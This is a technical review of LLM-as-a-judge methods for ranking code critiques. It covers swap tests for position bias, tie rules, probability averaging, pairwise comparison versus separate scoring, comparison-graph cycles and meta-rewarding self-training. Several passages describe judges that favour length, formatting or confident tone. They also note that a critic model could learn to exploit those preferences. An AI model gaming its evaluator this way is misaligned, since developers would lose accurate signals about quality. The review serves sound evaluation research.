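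The tie rule can look harmful on a test that doesn't allow ties. Soumik (2026), in a second study titled *Judging the Judges*, applied the rule to five judges of answers. On MT-Bench, where the human labels can include ties, agreement with people rose slightly for every judge, with the largest gain from 63.5 to 68.2 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash. On LLMBar, where one answer is clearly better, agreement fell for every judge, for example from 73.4 to 62.3 percent for GPT-4o and from 83.5 to 76.0 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Soumik concludes that the rule throws away correct verdicts on clear cases and advises against using it for them.

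The rule also discards wrong verdicts, but the judge gets no credit for this because a tie on LLMBar always counts as an error. The score of the judge in the worked example would fall from 80 percent to 70 if *f* is 0.5 and to 60 if *f* is 1, although it can tell just as many pairs apart as before. If each tie earned half a point, its expected score would stay at 80 percent.

A better prompt can reduce the number of inconsistent verdicts. With a minimal prompt, the tie rule turned 32.8 percent of Claude Sonnet 4's MT-Bench comparisons into ties. When the prompt also asked for step-by-step reasoning and scores on five criteria, the share of ties fell to 12.5 percent, and agreement with people rose from 58.8 to 69.5 percent. Both versions used two calls per pair.

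For training, dropping disagreements makes more sense. Direct preference optimisation needs a preferred item, which a tie doesn't supply, and a wrong label teaches the critic to prefer the worse critique. If *f* is 0.8, dropping disagreements reduces the share of wrong labels from 20 percent to under 9. The developer would need to start with about 1,370 pairs to end up with 1,000 for training. Adding pairs restores the quantity but not the hard cases, because the filter removes those from the added pairs too.

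Hard cases can be kept if the model does more work on them. Jwa, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Becoming Experienced Judges*, had GPT-4.1 choose between answers to questions about images. When its verdict changed with the order of the answers, the model wrote itself new instructions for that case and updated a general set of instructions from its own feedback. On one benchmark, this reduced the share of inconsistent pairs from about 20 to 6 percent. Their figures imply that about six in seven of the newly consistent verdicts were right, so the model could judge many of the inconsistent pairs correctly with more work. The procedure used 3.9 times as much text as a single verdict.

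### Averaging and repeating

A judge's verdicts can still favor one critique overall when they disagree. Suppose a judge gives Critique 1 a probability of 0.9 when it comes first and 0.4 when it comes second. The swap test records a tie because the judge picks the first critique both times, but the average probability for Critique 1 is 0.65, a moderate preference.

*The Format is the Filter* (2026) does something similar with verdicts in words. It turns them into numbers from +2, if the first item is much better, to −2, if the second is. If *v*₁ is the verdict in the original order and *v*₂ the verdict after the swap, then

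preference for the item = (*v*₁ − *v*₂) / 2

preference for the first position = (*v*₁ + *v*₂) / 2

If the judge calls Critique 1 much better when it comes first and Critique 2 slightly better when it comes first, the verdicts are +2 and +1. The preference for Critique 1 is 0.5 and the preference for the first position is 1.5. The calculation assumes that the steps on the scale are equal and that position adds the same amount in both orders, which may fail near the ends of the scale.

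*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* tested how much accuracy averaging recovers. Llama-3.1-8B chose between two answers or called a tie. Its accuracy on the RewardBench benchmark was 56.7 percent when the researchers combined its two finished verdicts, and 73.1 percent when they averaged the probabilities first and then took the most likely verdict. Ties earned half a point, so replacing them with random winners would not have raised the average score. The inconsistent pairs must therefore have contained information about which answer was better.

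Better judges may gain less from averaging. Lukassen and colleagues found that it changed the accuracy of typed decision models by between −0.2 and +3.8 points, and only one of the eight changes was clearly larger than chance. Averaging also needs access to the judge's probabilities or to graded verdicts. Reasoning before the verdict tends to push the probabilities towards 0 or 1, which leaves less to average.

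Taking the majority of repeated verdicts reduces the effect of random variation between runs. Yagubyan estimates that it takes 11 verdicts on average, and 15 on the least stable questions, for the majority to have a 95 percent chance of matching the majority of 50. The verdicts included both orders of presentation.

If the order stays fixed, a majority vote can strengthen the position effect. A judge that guesses the first position 80 percent of the time will choose it in 94 percent of five-vote majorities. Swapping the critiques and voting again filters out most of these guesses. In the worked example, 44 guesses would remain, 22 of them wrong, instead of 128 with 64 wrong, but each pair would take ten calls.

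Voting has done little for accuracy. Jwa and colleagues took the majority of five verdicts, which required five times the computation. Accuracy went from 62.9 to 62.7 percent on one benchmark and from 80.8 to 82.8 percent on the other. Consistency between the two orders rose by 0.9 and 2.8 points. Voting helps only when a judge usually gets a pair right but sometimes slips.

### Filtering criterion by criterion

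*CriterAlign* (Li, Cvejić and colleagues, 2026) filters a judge's verdicts separately for each criterion. When the order of the critiques is swapped, a judge may still choose Critique 1 as the one that found the worse bug but change its choice of which is easier to read. An ordinary swap test could discard both verdicts, including the consistent one.

One system compares pairs of code answers. It writes criteria for the task and, for each one, picks a winner, declares a tie or reports insufficient evidence. If a criterion ends in a tie, the system tries to split it into more specific ones. It then swaps the order of the answers, judges every criterion again and keeps only those whose verdicts match. A final judge reads the remaining criteria and chooses an answer.

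The researchers tested this on 3,785 pairs with Qwen2.5-VL-32B as the judge.

| Criterion verdicts | Total | First answer | Second answer | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 75,177 | 44.4% | 31.5% | 24.1% |
| After filtering | 55,511 | 40.3% | 42.0% | 17.7% |

The paper's text reports that the filter removed 25,464 verdicts, about 34 percent, but the totals in its table differ by only 19,666, or 26 percent. The paper does not explain the gap.

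According to the table, verdicts for the first answer fell from about 33,400 to 22,400, while those for the second barely changed, from 23,700 to 23,300. This is expected from a judge that favours the first position, because when it chooses the second answer anyway, it usually has a real preference. Nearly half of the ties also disappeared, because a tie in one order and a win in the other do not match.

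The filter removed at least one criterion from about 93 percent of the pairs, but kept every pair in the data. It removed most of the bias towards the first position, but raised agreement with human preferences by only one percentage point, from 63.6 to 64.6 percent, or about 38 pairs. The final judge still receives the two answers in only one order, so position can affect the last step too.

In one example in the paper, the criterion-based system chose the right answer but missed the main reason for it. The task was to print Rule 30, a pattern in which each cell's next state depends on the cell and its two neighbours. Solution A applies the wrong rule in three of the eight possible cases and, starting from one live cell, prints a single diagonal line. A judge that gave one overall verdict preferred Solution A for its simplicity. The criterion-based system chose Solution B, which applies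 the rule correctly, but none of the five criteria printed in support of that choice is about the bug in Solution A. They concern matters such as colour and the edges of the grid. In one of them, the system credits Solution B with letting the user change settings while the program runs, which neither solution does.

### Disagreements in a comparison graph

Some inconsistencies show up only across several pairs. If a judge prefers critic A to B, B to C, and C to A, each verdict may pass the swap test, but no ranking can satisfy all three. Researchers can draw the verdicts as a *comparison graph*, with a point for each critic and an arrow from the winner to the loser of each pair. Such contradictions appear as cycles.

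Huang, Sun and Yang (2026) rank 20 chat models in *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs*. Their Prometheus judge compares each pair of answers in both orders, and they keep the verdict if it is the same both times. If it differs, the judge scores each answer separately and the higher score wins, with equal scores counted as a tie. The verdicts then go into a graph.

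The researchers also had GPT-5.2 write four paraphrases of each question, and they made a separate graph for every version. For each subject, they kept the 25 of 50 graphs with the fewest short cycles, then fitted a ranking that counts a tie as half a win for each side. Each question requires 950 comparisons across its five versions, which take at least 1,900 calls to the Prometheus judge.

Removing the graphs with the most cycles raised the average rank correlation with a ranking based on human votes. It rose from about 0.83 to 0.86 with Prometheus as the judge, and from 0.86 to 0.89 with GPT-5, which judged each pair in only one order. The rankings improved in five of eight subjects for each judge. These figures do not include the effect of using scores to settle disagreements.

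The filter may also remove reasonable verdicts. Suppose A ties with B, B ties with C, and A beats C. Huang and colleagues represent a tie as arrows in both directions, so this pattern contains a cycle and counts against the graph. Brocai and Becker argue that the pattern can be sensible, because two differences that are each too small for the judge to detect may add up to one that it can.

### Consistent and wrong

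A judge that always prefers the longer critique would pass every swap test, because swapping the critiques doesn't change their lengths. Its repeated votes would all agree, and its comparison graphs would have no cycles, because critiques can be ranked by length.

This judge would choose Critique 1 over Critique 2 in both orders because Critique 1 is longer. If a few remarks about blank lines and variable names made Critique 2 the longer one, the judge would choose it instead, again in both orders. The filter would then pass a preference pair that teaches a critic to ignore the hole in the /safedir function and write more about style.

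Real judges have come close to this. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained lists and made them longer by repeating each list in different words. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded version for 21 of the 23, and GPT-4 did so for two. By contrast, all five 2026 language models that Lukassen and colleagues studied tended to turn against a better answer when it was padded. A fixed preference for either longer or shorter answers passes the swap test.

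Formatting has a similar effect. Soumik found that four of five judges strongly preferred text with headings and bullet points to plain prose with the same content. On a scale where 1 means always choosing the formatted version and −1 means never choosing it, these four scored between 0.40 and 0.76. The swap test changed these scores by at most 0.06.

The table gives results from Jwa and colleagues for GPT-4.1 on 1,247 pairs of answers about images, which show how much consistency and correctness can differ. Subtracting the second column from the first gives the verdicts that were wrong in both orders.

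| Method | Same verdict in both orders | Right in both orders | Wrong in both orders | Consistent verdicts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompt | 80.1% | 52.9% | 27.2% | 66% |
| Instructions updated on inconsistent pairs | 94.0% | 64.8% | 29.2% | 69% |
| Instructions updated on all pairs | 80.5% | 64.6% | 15.9% | 80% |
| Prompt tuned on labelled examples | 74.9% | 61.5% | 13.4% | 82% |

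With the fixed prompt, a swap test would have discarded a fifth of the pairs and raised accuracy only from 63 to 66 percent. The most consistent method was wrong in both orders more often than any other, because it made no changes to pairs that were already consistent, including those the model had judged wrongly. Among verdicts that passed the swap test, those from the least consistent method were the most often correct. On a second benchmark, the four methods were much closer, with 85 to 89 percent of consistent verdicts correct.

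Pairs with a known reference flaw can expose errors the judge makes consistently, and padding each critique in turn shows whether the judge follows length instead of content. Testing only one side can mislead. When Lukassen and colleagues added a fake citation to the worse answer, the median typed decision model's accuracy rose from 66 to 81 percent, because the model counted the citation against the answer. When they added one to the better answer, accuracy fell to 41 percent.

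## Comparing two critiques or scoring each one

A judge can compare two critiques directly, or it can score each one separately and the developer can compare the scores. The two methods often disagree. Wang and colleagues tried both on critiques when they evaluated Shepherd in 2023, and they recommend direct comparison. Most later tests used answers instead of critiques, and several of them favour scoring.

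### GPT-4's two opinions of Shepherd

Wang and colleagues had Shepherd, two other small models (Alpaca and SelFee) and ChatGPT critique 352 answers. GPT-4 then scored each critique separately from 1 to 7. A critique that misjudged whether the answer was correct could score at most 3. One that judged this correctly scored at least 4, and more if it named the main errors or made useful suggestions. Human raters used the same scale.

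| Critic | GPT-4's average score | People's average, as printed | People's average, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 4.69 | 2.91 | 2.82 |
| SelFee | 5.49 | 3.84 | 3.60 |
| ChatGPT | 6.25 | 4.59 | 4.31 |
| Shepherd | 5.37 | 4.41 | 4.55 |

The last column averages the scores the paper gives for its seven test sets. The printed averages contain errors, since ChatGPT's average of 4.59 is higher than any of its seven scores.

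GPT-4 and people also compared Shepherd's critiques with those of each rival.

| Shepherd against | Win rate, GPT-4 as judge | Win rate, people as judges |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 87.0% | 72.4% |
| SelFee | 53.0% | 59.7% |
| ChatGPT | 56.0% | 49.6% |

GPT-4 scored Shepherd's critiques almost a point below ChatGPT's and slightly below SelFee's, but preferred Shepherd's to both when it compared them directly. People judged Shepherd's critiques much better than SelFee's and about as good as ChatGPT's, so GPT-4's comparisons matched human judgment more closely than its scores did.

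Wang and colleagues give three reasons for distrusting GPT-4's scores: they were too high, they favored SelFee's habit of adding vague suggestions, and they differed too little between critics. The high scores distort the comparison because the inflation was uneven. GPT-4 scored Alpaca, SelFee and ChatGPT about 1.9 points above the recalculated human averages, but Shepherd only 0.8 above. The complaint about small gaps is weaker, since the best and worst critics were 1.56 points apart in GPT-4's scores and 1.73 in people's.

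The case for comparison is also weaker than it looks. People always saw the competing critiques side by side, even when scoring them, but GPT-4 saw them that way only when comparing. The scoring prompt also bases the score first on whether the critique is right about the answer, which the comparison prompt does not mention. These different criteria may explain some of the difference between the two methods.

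The paper's main text doesn't mention a swap test or a random order. In Zheng and colleagues' study, GPT-4 changed its verdict on about a third of pairs of very similar answers when their order changed, so a fixed order could easily explain a win rate of 53 or 56 percent. GPT-4 and people also disagreed about whether Shepherd or ChatGPT was better on three of the seven test sets, which the averages don't show. On one of these, PIQA, Shepherd's win rate was 66 percent with GPT-4 as the judge and 43 percent with people.

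Some errors would probably occur with either method. In one case, Shepherd was the only critic to flag a wrong answer. GPT-4 lacked the relevant knowledge, so it gave Shepherd a low score and gave high scores to the critics that had approved the answer.

### Rewriting the losing answer

Comparison can also give too much weight to differences that should not matter. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues tested this in *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) by changing the style of answers. Four open models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, judged pairs of answers from MT-Bench both by comparing them and by scoring each one separately from 1 to 7. The researchers then had OpenAI's o3-mini rewrite the answer the judge had preferred less, making it more assertive, more wordy and academic, or more flattering. They told o3-mini not to change any facts or figures or correct any mistakes. They counted a flip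 if the judge then preferred the rewritten answer.

Comparisons flipped about 35 percent of the time and scores about 9 percent. The gap appeared with every judge and every style, with rates between 25 and 43 percent for comparisons and between 7 and 12 percent for scores. The judges saw each pair in both orders, so a position effect does not explain the gap.

A judge that gives every answer a 6 will never flip, so a low flip rate doesn't prove good judgment. To address this, the researchers ran a second experiment using prompts with three formatting rules each, such as a fixed number of paragraphs, and a program that checked whether answers followed them. Judges had to identify the better of two answers, one that followed all three rules and one that broke at least one. They usually did so with either method, especially when the worse answer broke several rules. When the researchers made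 the worse answer more assertive, comparisons became much less accurate, particularly if it broke only one or two rules, while scores stayed about as accurate as before. The scores evidently reflected the broken rules and depended little on tone.

When both answers followed every rule, the judge gave them equal scores in 85 to 93 percent of cases. When it compared the answers directly, it declared a tie in only 2 to 7 percent of cases, although the prompt allowed ties and limited the judge to considering format.

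These were open models from 2024. Some flips on MT-Bench may have been reasonable, since clear and confident writing can improve an answer to an open question. The experiment with formatting rules avoids that problem, but counting paragraphs is much easier than checking a claim about abspath().

Critiques seem at least as vulnerable to this bias, because critics differ so much in how alarmed they sound. Critique 2 could say, with no new content, "This function violates basic documentation standards and must not ship without a docstring." A judge that sees this next to a calmly worded Critique 1 may take the stronger language as a sign of a more serious flaw. A critic could benefit from this as chatbots did in another test by Tripathi and colleagues. When they made the answers of the three lowest-ranked models more assertive, those models rose sharply in a ranking based on comparisons but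 less in one based on scores.

### Why the methods disagree

A judge that scores critiques one at a time has to decide what a 6 means without seeing another critique. It also tends to use only a few numbers, so critiques of somewhat different quality often get the same score. A judge that sees both critiques can compare them directly and ignore what they share, such as the difficulty of the code. But its verdict then depends entirely on how the critiques differ, and if they are about equally good, the main difference may be their tone.

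Suppose a judge's underlying ratings of two critiques are 6.3 and 5.8. Asked for whole-number scores, it gives both a 6. Asked to compare them, it picks the first. Rewriting the second critique in a more confident tone raises its rating by 0.6, to 6.4. Both scores are still 6, but the judge now picks the second critique when comparing. Rounding hides both the real difference between the critiques and the judge's bias toward a confident tone. If the critiques had been three points apart, the rewrite would not have changed the winner under either method.

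Yagubyan warns that comparison creates certainty about differences that barely exist. In the study of 29 questions, the average gap between the two answers' scores was 0.19 points out of 10 for one judge and 0.36 for the other, yet both judges regularly picked a winner when asked to compare the answers.

The scores may also have been too crude to show real differences. Both sets of answers scored so near the top of the scale that there was little room for a gap, and a single score had a margin of error of about 1.2 points. The statistical test could detect only whether one model's answers scored higher overall, so it would have found no difference even if each model had clearly won half of the questions.

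Checking whether such winners are really better requires an outside standard. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* uses the reference scores that came with its data to check GPT-5's judgments of answers. GPT-5 compared the 7,000 pairs mentioned earlier and also scored each answer separately, and the study checked both sets of results.

| | Separate scores from 0 to 100 | Comparison |
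|---|---|---|
| Ties | 59.8% | 3.9% |
| Agreement with the reference, leaving out ties | 75.2% | 81.1% |
| Agreement with the reference, counting ties as half right | 60.5% | 80.6% |

GPT-5 could give any score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different scores. In 87 percent of the pairs it scored equally, one answer had a higher reference score. When GPT-5 compared those answers directly, it nearly always named a winner, and it was right 78.5 percent of the time. So in most of the ties, GPT-5 could detect a difference that its scores didn't show. The pairs included 500 easy ones with a deliberately bad answer, which makes both methods look slightly more accurate, and the reference scores are an imperfect measure of quality.

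By contrast, a tie was the right verdict in Tripathi and colleagues' experiment with equally good answers. A judge that often gives equal scores does well only when the items really are equal. Ties also complicate the interpretation of a measure in *TrustJudge* (2025), which counts an inconsistency whenever a judge's scores and its comparison give different results, including when the scores tie and the comparison names a winner. By that measure, at least 56 percent of GPT-5's pairs would be inconsistent, even though its comparisons were mostly right.

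Separate scores can also mislead when they are pooled across questions. GPT-5's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference across all the answers, but only 0.27 among answers to the same question. About three quarters of the variation in its scores was between questions, so much of its agreement came from recognising which questions had generally good answers. A judge of critiques could likewise notice that critiques of simple programs tend to be good, without being able to tell which of two critiques of the /safedir function is better. Correlations across many answers, such as those in *CRITICEVAL*, may therefore overstate how well a judge would choose between two critiques.

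Comparison may add less to scoring when the judge is stronger. In a smaller test on 500 questions, each judge scored four answers per question, and the highest-scoring one was selected. With GPT-5.2 as the judge, this method achieved 69 percent of the improvement over random choice that a perfect selector would achieve. With four other judges, including Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, it achieved between 19 and 48 percent.

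### Judging code by score and by comparison

Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Replace Human Evaluators?*, advise developers who work with code to prefer scoring. They had 12 models translate, write and summarise code, and two human evaluators scored 450 of the resulting answers from 1 to 5. If the human scores of two answers differed by less than half a point, the researchers called the pair a tie, which was the case for about a third of the pairs. Several judges then scored the answers one by one and also compared them in both orders. These are the results for GPT-4o:

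| Task | Correlation between GPT-4o's scores and human scores | GPT-4o's accuracy when comparing |
|---|---|---|
| Translating code | 0.79 | 57.3% |
| Writing code | 0.57 | 49.3% |
| Summarising code | 0.23 | 25.0% |

Random guessing would be right a third of the time. The most accurate judge, which used GPT-4o with a more elaborate procedure, was right 65.3 percent of the time on translation.

The low accuracy figures do not show that scoring works better, because a correlation of 0.79 and an accuracy of 57.3 percent are different quantities and cannot be compared directly. A fair test would turn the individual scores into wins and ties for the same pairs and count how many were right. The tie rule also limits accuracy, because a judge that never calls a tie can be right about at most two thirds of these pairs, however well it tells good code from bad. Both methods did worst on summaries,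 so a large part of the difficulty comes from the task.

The researchers also report that the judges were very inconsistent when the answers changed places. According to their table, G-Eval, a method that averages 20 verdicts from GPT-4o, gave the same judgment in both orders for only 17.3 percent of translation pairs. That figure can't be the share of pairs for which it chose the same answer both times, because that share must be at least 29 percent. G-Eval was right in 194 of 300 comparisons, which cover 150 pairs in two orders each. Being right once on every pair would give only 150 correct verdicts, so it must have been right both times on at least 44 pairs.

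The table may count how often a judge repeated the same label, such as "First", after the swap. If so, a low figure would be a good sign. This would also explain why Llama 2 has the highest figure, 78.7 percent, despite being barely more accurate than chance. It may have given the same label whatever the order. Either way, the table is poor evidence that comparison is unstable on code.

### Three critiques and no winner

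The cycles that turn up in comparison graphs can arise even when every single verdict is sensible. Suppose a third critique of the /safedir function reports only the problem with symbolic links, but explains at length how to reproduce it. A judge ranks the three critiques on three criteria:

| | Seriousness of the flaw | Accuracy and evidence | Brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critique 1 | 1st | 3rd | 2nd |
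| Critique 2 | 3rd | 2nd | 1st |
| Critique 3 | 2nd | 1st | 3rd |

If the judge picks whichever critique is ahead on more criteria, it picks Critique 2 over Critique 1 for accuracy and brevity, Critique 1 over Critique 3 for seriousness and brevity, and Critique 3 over Critique 2 for seriousness and accuracy, so each critique wins once and loses once.

Separate scores cannot form a cycle, because numbers always have an order. Here, adding up the ranks gives each critique a total of 6, so a judge that scored this way would report a three-way tie, which describes the situation better than any single comparison does.

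Tripathi and colleagues looked for non-transitive preferences, meaning sets of three answers in which a judge preferred A to B and B to C but not A to C. They found this in 10.8 percent of cases with Llama 3 8B as the judge and 7.6 percent with the 70B version. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that GPT-4-Turbo's preferences became less transitive as the models it compared became more similar. GPT-3.5-Turbo's preferences were less transitive than GPT-4-Turbo's throughout, probably because it could not tell the answers apart.

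True cycles may be less common than such figures suggest. Brocai and Becker found that most violations in their data were of a kind they consider reasonable, in which a judge ties A with B and B with C but prefers A to C. Judges that produced these patterns more often also changed their verdicts more often when the order was swapped (correlation 0.93), so a developer who already runs swap tests would learn little more from counting the patterns.

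Cycles matter most when a developer tries to save computation. Comparing every pair of *n* critiques takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 calls to the judge, or *n*(*n* − 1) with a swap test. A knockout tournament needs only *n* − 1 matches.

| Critiques | Scoring each once | Every pair, both orders | Knockout, both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 12 | 6 |
| 10 | 10 | 90 | 18 |
| 28 | 28 | 756 | 54 |

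The last row uses the number of candidates in CriticGPT's search. With only two critiques, a swap test takes no more calls than scoring. With 28, swap-testing every pair takes 27 times as many calls as scoring. The knockout needs few calls, but it relies on the assumption that a critique that beats the winner of a match would also beat the loser. In the example above, whichever critique sits out the first match wins, so the result depends on the draw.

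The extra calls don't always lead to a better choice. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* also tested the choice among four answers while tracking how much text each method used. Comparing every pair did worse than scoring, both with GPT-4.1-mini and in a small trial with GPT-5. The advantage GPT-5 showed on single pairs therefore may not carry over to larger sets.

A developer could instead show the judge all the critiques at once, but one item can change how the judge ranks the others. Tripathi and colleagues had Llama 3 models rank three answers and then replaced one. The order of the other two reversed in 7 to 17 percent of cases.

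### Reading a score from the judge's probabilities

Some ties disappear if the developer uses more of what the judge produces. Before a model writes a score, it assigns a probability to each possible number. Normally it writes the most likely one, and the rest of the information is lost. Suppose a judge assigns these probabilities:

| Score | 5 | 6 | 7 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First critique | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 6.3 |
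| Second critique | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 5.7 |

The most likely score is 6 for both critiques, so they tie. But the first critique has the higher average, calculated by multiplying each score by its probability and adding the results.

*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* tested this with four models that judged answers. The table shows how often each model, without reasoning first, identified the better answer on RewardBench by scoring each answer or by choosing between them.

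| Judge | Separate scores, most likely number | Separate scores, average | Both scored in one prompt, average | Direct choice, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.0% | 88.0% | 87.6% | 90.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.2% | 79.3% | 76.8% | 68.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 62.7% | 72.1% | 71.0% | 59.1% |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 66.0% | 75.2% | 70.8% | 48.8% |

Averaging improved every judge's separate scores by 4 to 9 points. A finer scale helped less reliably. When the researchers asked for scores out of 99 instead of 9, ties between the most likely scores fell from 35 to 24 percent for Llama but rose from 17 to 20 percent for GPT-4o.

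GPT-4o did best when it chose directly between the answers, while the three small models did best with separate, averaged scores for each answer. Reasoning before choosing improved the small models' direct choices, but their averaged scores without reasoning were still better. The researchers suggest that a model must be fairly capable to use two answers at once. If so, evidence from small judges may understate how well current models compare critiques.

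When a provider does not reveal a model's probabilities, a developer can ask for a score many times and average the results, as G-Eval does. In the study by Wang, Guo and colleagues, averaging 20 scores from GPT-4o raised the correlation with human scores from 0.57 to 0.63 for written code but lowered it from 0.79 to 0.77 for translated code.

### Scoring judgments against a rubric

A rubric gives a judge that sees only one item a standard to measure it against. Li, Mohamud and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs as Meta-Judges*, used one to score judgments, which are close relatives of critiques. GPT-4o-mini first compared 350 pairs of answers to difficult questions and explained its choices. Other models then scored each of these judgments from 1 to 5 on seven criteria, and the researchers combined the scores with fixed weights:

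- accuracy and logical soundness, 0.2 each;
- completeness and relevance, 0.15 each;
- fairness, clarity and impact, 0.1 each.

They kept only the judgments that scored above 4.5. Since each question had a known right answer, they could count how many of the kept judgments were correct.

| Filter | Correct judgments among those kept |
|---|---|
| None | 61.7% |
| One overall score from the judge itself | 68.9% |
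| Two models discuss and score | 72.6% |
| Two models' weighted scores, averaged | 75.6% |
| Majority of two models above the threshold | 77.3% |

The gain over no filter is large, but the researchers chose the two models because they had done best on the same 350 judgments, so the gain would probably be smaller on new ones. The measure also doesn't reflect how many correct judgments the filter discards. On coding questions, the share of correct judgments rose from 59.5 to 85.7 percent, but there were only 42 coding judgments before filtering and fewer after.

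The form of the question affected the result. When the meta-judge only had to say whether a judgment was correct, the result was between 61.6 and 63.4 percent, hardly better than with no filter. When the models gave scores instead, the researchers could set a high threshold and keep only the judgments with the highest scores.

With these weights, a critique can pass despite making a false claim. If Critique 1 got 3 for accuracy because of its false last sentence and 5 for everything else, its total would be 4.6, and it would pass. A developer who wants to exclude hallucinated bugs should set a separate minimum for accuracy instead of relying on the total. The researchers also found that simpler rubrics worked better for code, where criteria such as fairness mean little.

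Silva and colleagues contrast this method with *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, where the judge compares two judgments. The experiment does not show which method is better. Li and colleagues took the criteria for their single overall score from the *Meta-Rewarding* prompt, but their judges did not compare judgments in pairs.

Newer work suggests that the most useful part of a rubric is the correct answer. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Lin (2026) had models answer 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national examinations, then had GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 grade the answers at different levels of reasoning effort. More expensive judges, including Claude Opus 5, gave almost the same scores and did not agree with one another any more closely. For 12 of the questions, Lin then removed parts of the rubric and measured how well the judges agreed on each answer's score,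 where 1 means it makes no difference who grades.

| What the judge had | Agreement between judges |
|---|---|
| Official answer and detailed criteria | 0.880 |
| Official answer only | 0.888 |
| Neither | 0.628 |

Removing the criteria made almost no difference. Removing the official answer as well reduced agreement, raised scores by 7 percent of full marks, and made the amount of reasoning matter again. The judges' scores also varied less on the questions that had separated the answers well, which fits the idea that a judge without a standard gives similar scores to everything.

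Lin had no human graders, so these figures measure agreement, not correctness. In two basic checks, blank answer sheets always scored zero and the official answers averaged 99 percent of full marks. For a judge of critiques, the closest equivalent to an official answer is a description of the reference flaw. *CRITICEVAL* found that reference critiques helped judges from 2023 and 2024, and Lin's results suggest that a modern judge may need little else. But unlike an exam question, which usually has one right answer, a program may contain a second bug that the reference leaves out.

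### When to compare critiques and when to score them

If a developer has a strong judge, two critiques of the same answer and no reference flaw, comparison is probably the better choice. The judge can notice from one critique something the other missed, and it does not have to decide what a score of 6 means. Comparison also produces far fewer ties, which matters when the verdicts will be used as preference pairs.

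Comparison is riskier when the critics write in very different styles, or when one of them could learn what the judge tends to pick. The developer can test for this by rewriting the losing critiques in a more confident tone, as Tripathi and colleagues did with answers, and having the judge compare each pair again. If many verdicts change, separate scores are safer, though they will produce more ties. Separate scores are also more promising for a small judge, especially if the developer can read its probabilities.

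Sometimes the developer needs to know whether a critique is good at all. If two critiques both miss the hole in the /safedir function, a comparison still produces a winner, but a score can show that neither is fit to send to a programmer. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) makes a similar point about educational feedback and grading, where a judge has to say how good a piece of work is, not only whether it beats another. Scoring is even more attractive when there is a known reference flaw, because the judge can check each critique against it.

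A developer could also combine the two methods. With 28 critiques, they could score each one against the reference flaw, keep the best four, and compare those in both orders. This takes 28 + 12 = 40 calls, while comparing every pair in both orders takes 756. The best critique is lost if its score is too low, so the developer should keep more critiques when scores are close.

Comparisons can also help train a judge that later scores items one at a time. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) builds pairs from single training items and trains a small judge on both the pairs and the single items. This raised the judge's F1, averaged over the criteria, by 2.5 points over training on single items alone. A critic's developer could do the same with pairs of critiques that differ only in whether they report the reference flaw, so that the judge learns to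 score critiques on whether they report the flaw rather than on their tone.

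## What happens when a model trains on its own verdicts

A model that writes critiques can also compare them and then train on the results. This requires no human labels, and developers can repeat it as often as they like. In one attempt, the model's answers improved over four rounds, but after a single round its choices between critiques depended mostly on the score at the end of each critique. Later methods try to prevent this by basing the choice on something the model cannot change, such as a known correct score or a human critique.

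### One full cycle

In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, one small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, writes answers, judges them and compares its own judgments. The researchers first trained it on answers that people had ranked, so that it could act as a judge. Each cycle then goes as follows:

1. The model writes seven answers to each of 5,000 prompts.
2. It judges every answer 11 times. Each judgment is a critique that ends in a score out of five. One cycle produces about 385,000 of them.
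3. The average of the 11 scores ranks the seven answers to a prompt. A high-scoring and a low-scoring answer form a preference pair for training the model to write answers.
4. From the same seven answers, the researchers pick the one whose 11 scores vary most, because the model is least certain how to judge it.
5. The model acts as meta-judge and compares the 11 judgments of that answer in pairs. There are 55 pairs, and it sees each pair in both orders, which makes 110 comparisons.
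6. A fitting procedure turns the verdicts into an Elo score for each judgment. The judgments with the highest and lowest scores form a preference pair for training the model to write judgments.
7. The model trains on both kinds of pair by direct preference optimisation, and the result starts the next cycle.

The model learns to write judgments like those that won. It never trains on the comparisons themselves, so its skill as a meta-judge changes only as a side effect.

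### From verdicts to Elo scores

The weights that the researchers used to correct for position are

weight of a first-place win = second-place wins / all wins

weight of a second-place win = first-place wins / all wins

Suppose the judgment shown first wins 600 of 1,000 comparisons and the one shown second wins 400. Each win in the first position then counts as 0.4 and each win in the second position as 0.6, so both positions get the same total credit (600 × 0.4 = 400 × 0.6 = 240).

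The credits go into a *battle matrix*, a table with a row and a column for each judgment. The entry *B*_mn is the credit that judgment *m* earns against judgment *n*. With the weights above, a pair of judgments X and Y can produce these entries:

| Verdicts in the two orders | Credit for X | Credit for Y |
|---|---|---|
| X wins both times | 0.4 + 0.6 = 1 | 0 |
| The judgment shown first wins both times | 0.4 | 0.4 |
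| The judgment shown second wins both times | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| X wins when shown first, and the other verdict is unreadable | 0.4 | 0 |

The Elo scores are the ratings *R* that make this sum as large as possible:

Σ *B*_mn × log( e^(R_m − R_n) / (1 + e^(R_m − R_n)) )

The fraction is the predicted probability that *m* beats *n*, so the procedure fits the ratings that make the observed wins most likely, counting each win by its weight.

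For example, suppose X beats Y in both orders, Y beats Z in both orders, and the meta-judge picks whichever of X and Z comes first. The best ratings are 0.91 for X, 0 for Y and −0.91 for Z. If every win counted 0.5 instead, the ratings would be 0.76, 0 and −0.76. Either way, the ranking is the same, and X and Z form the preference pair.

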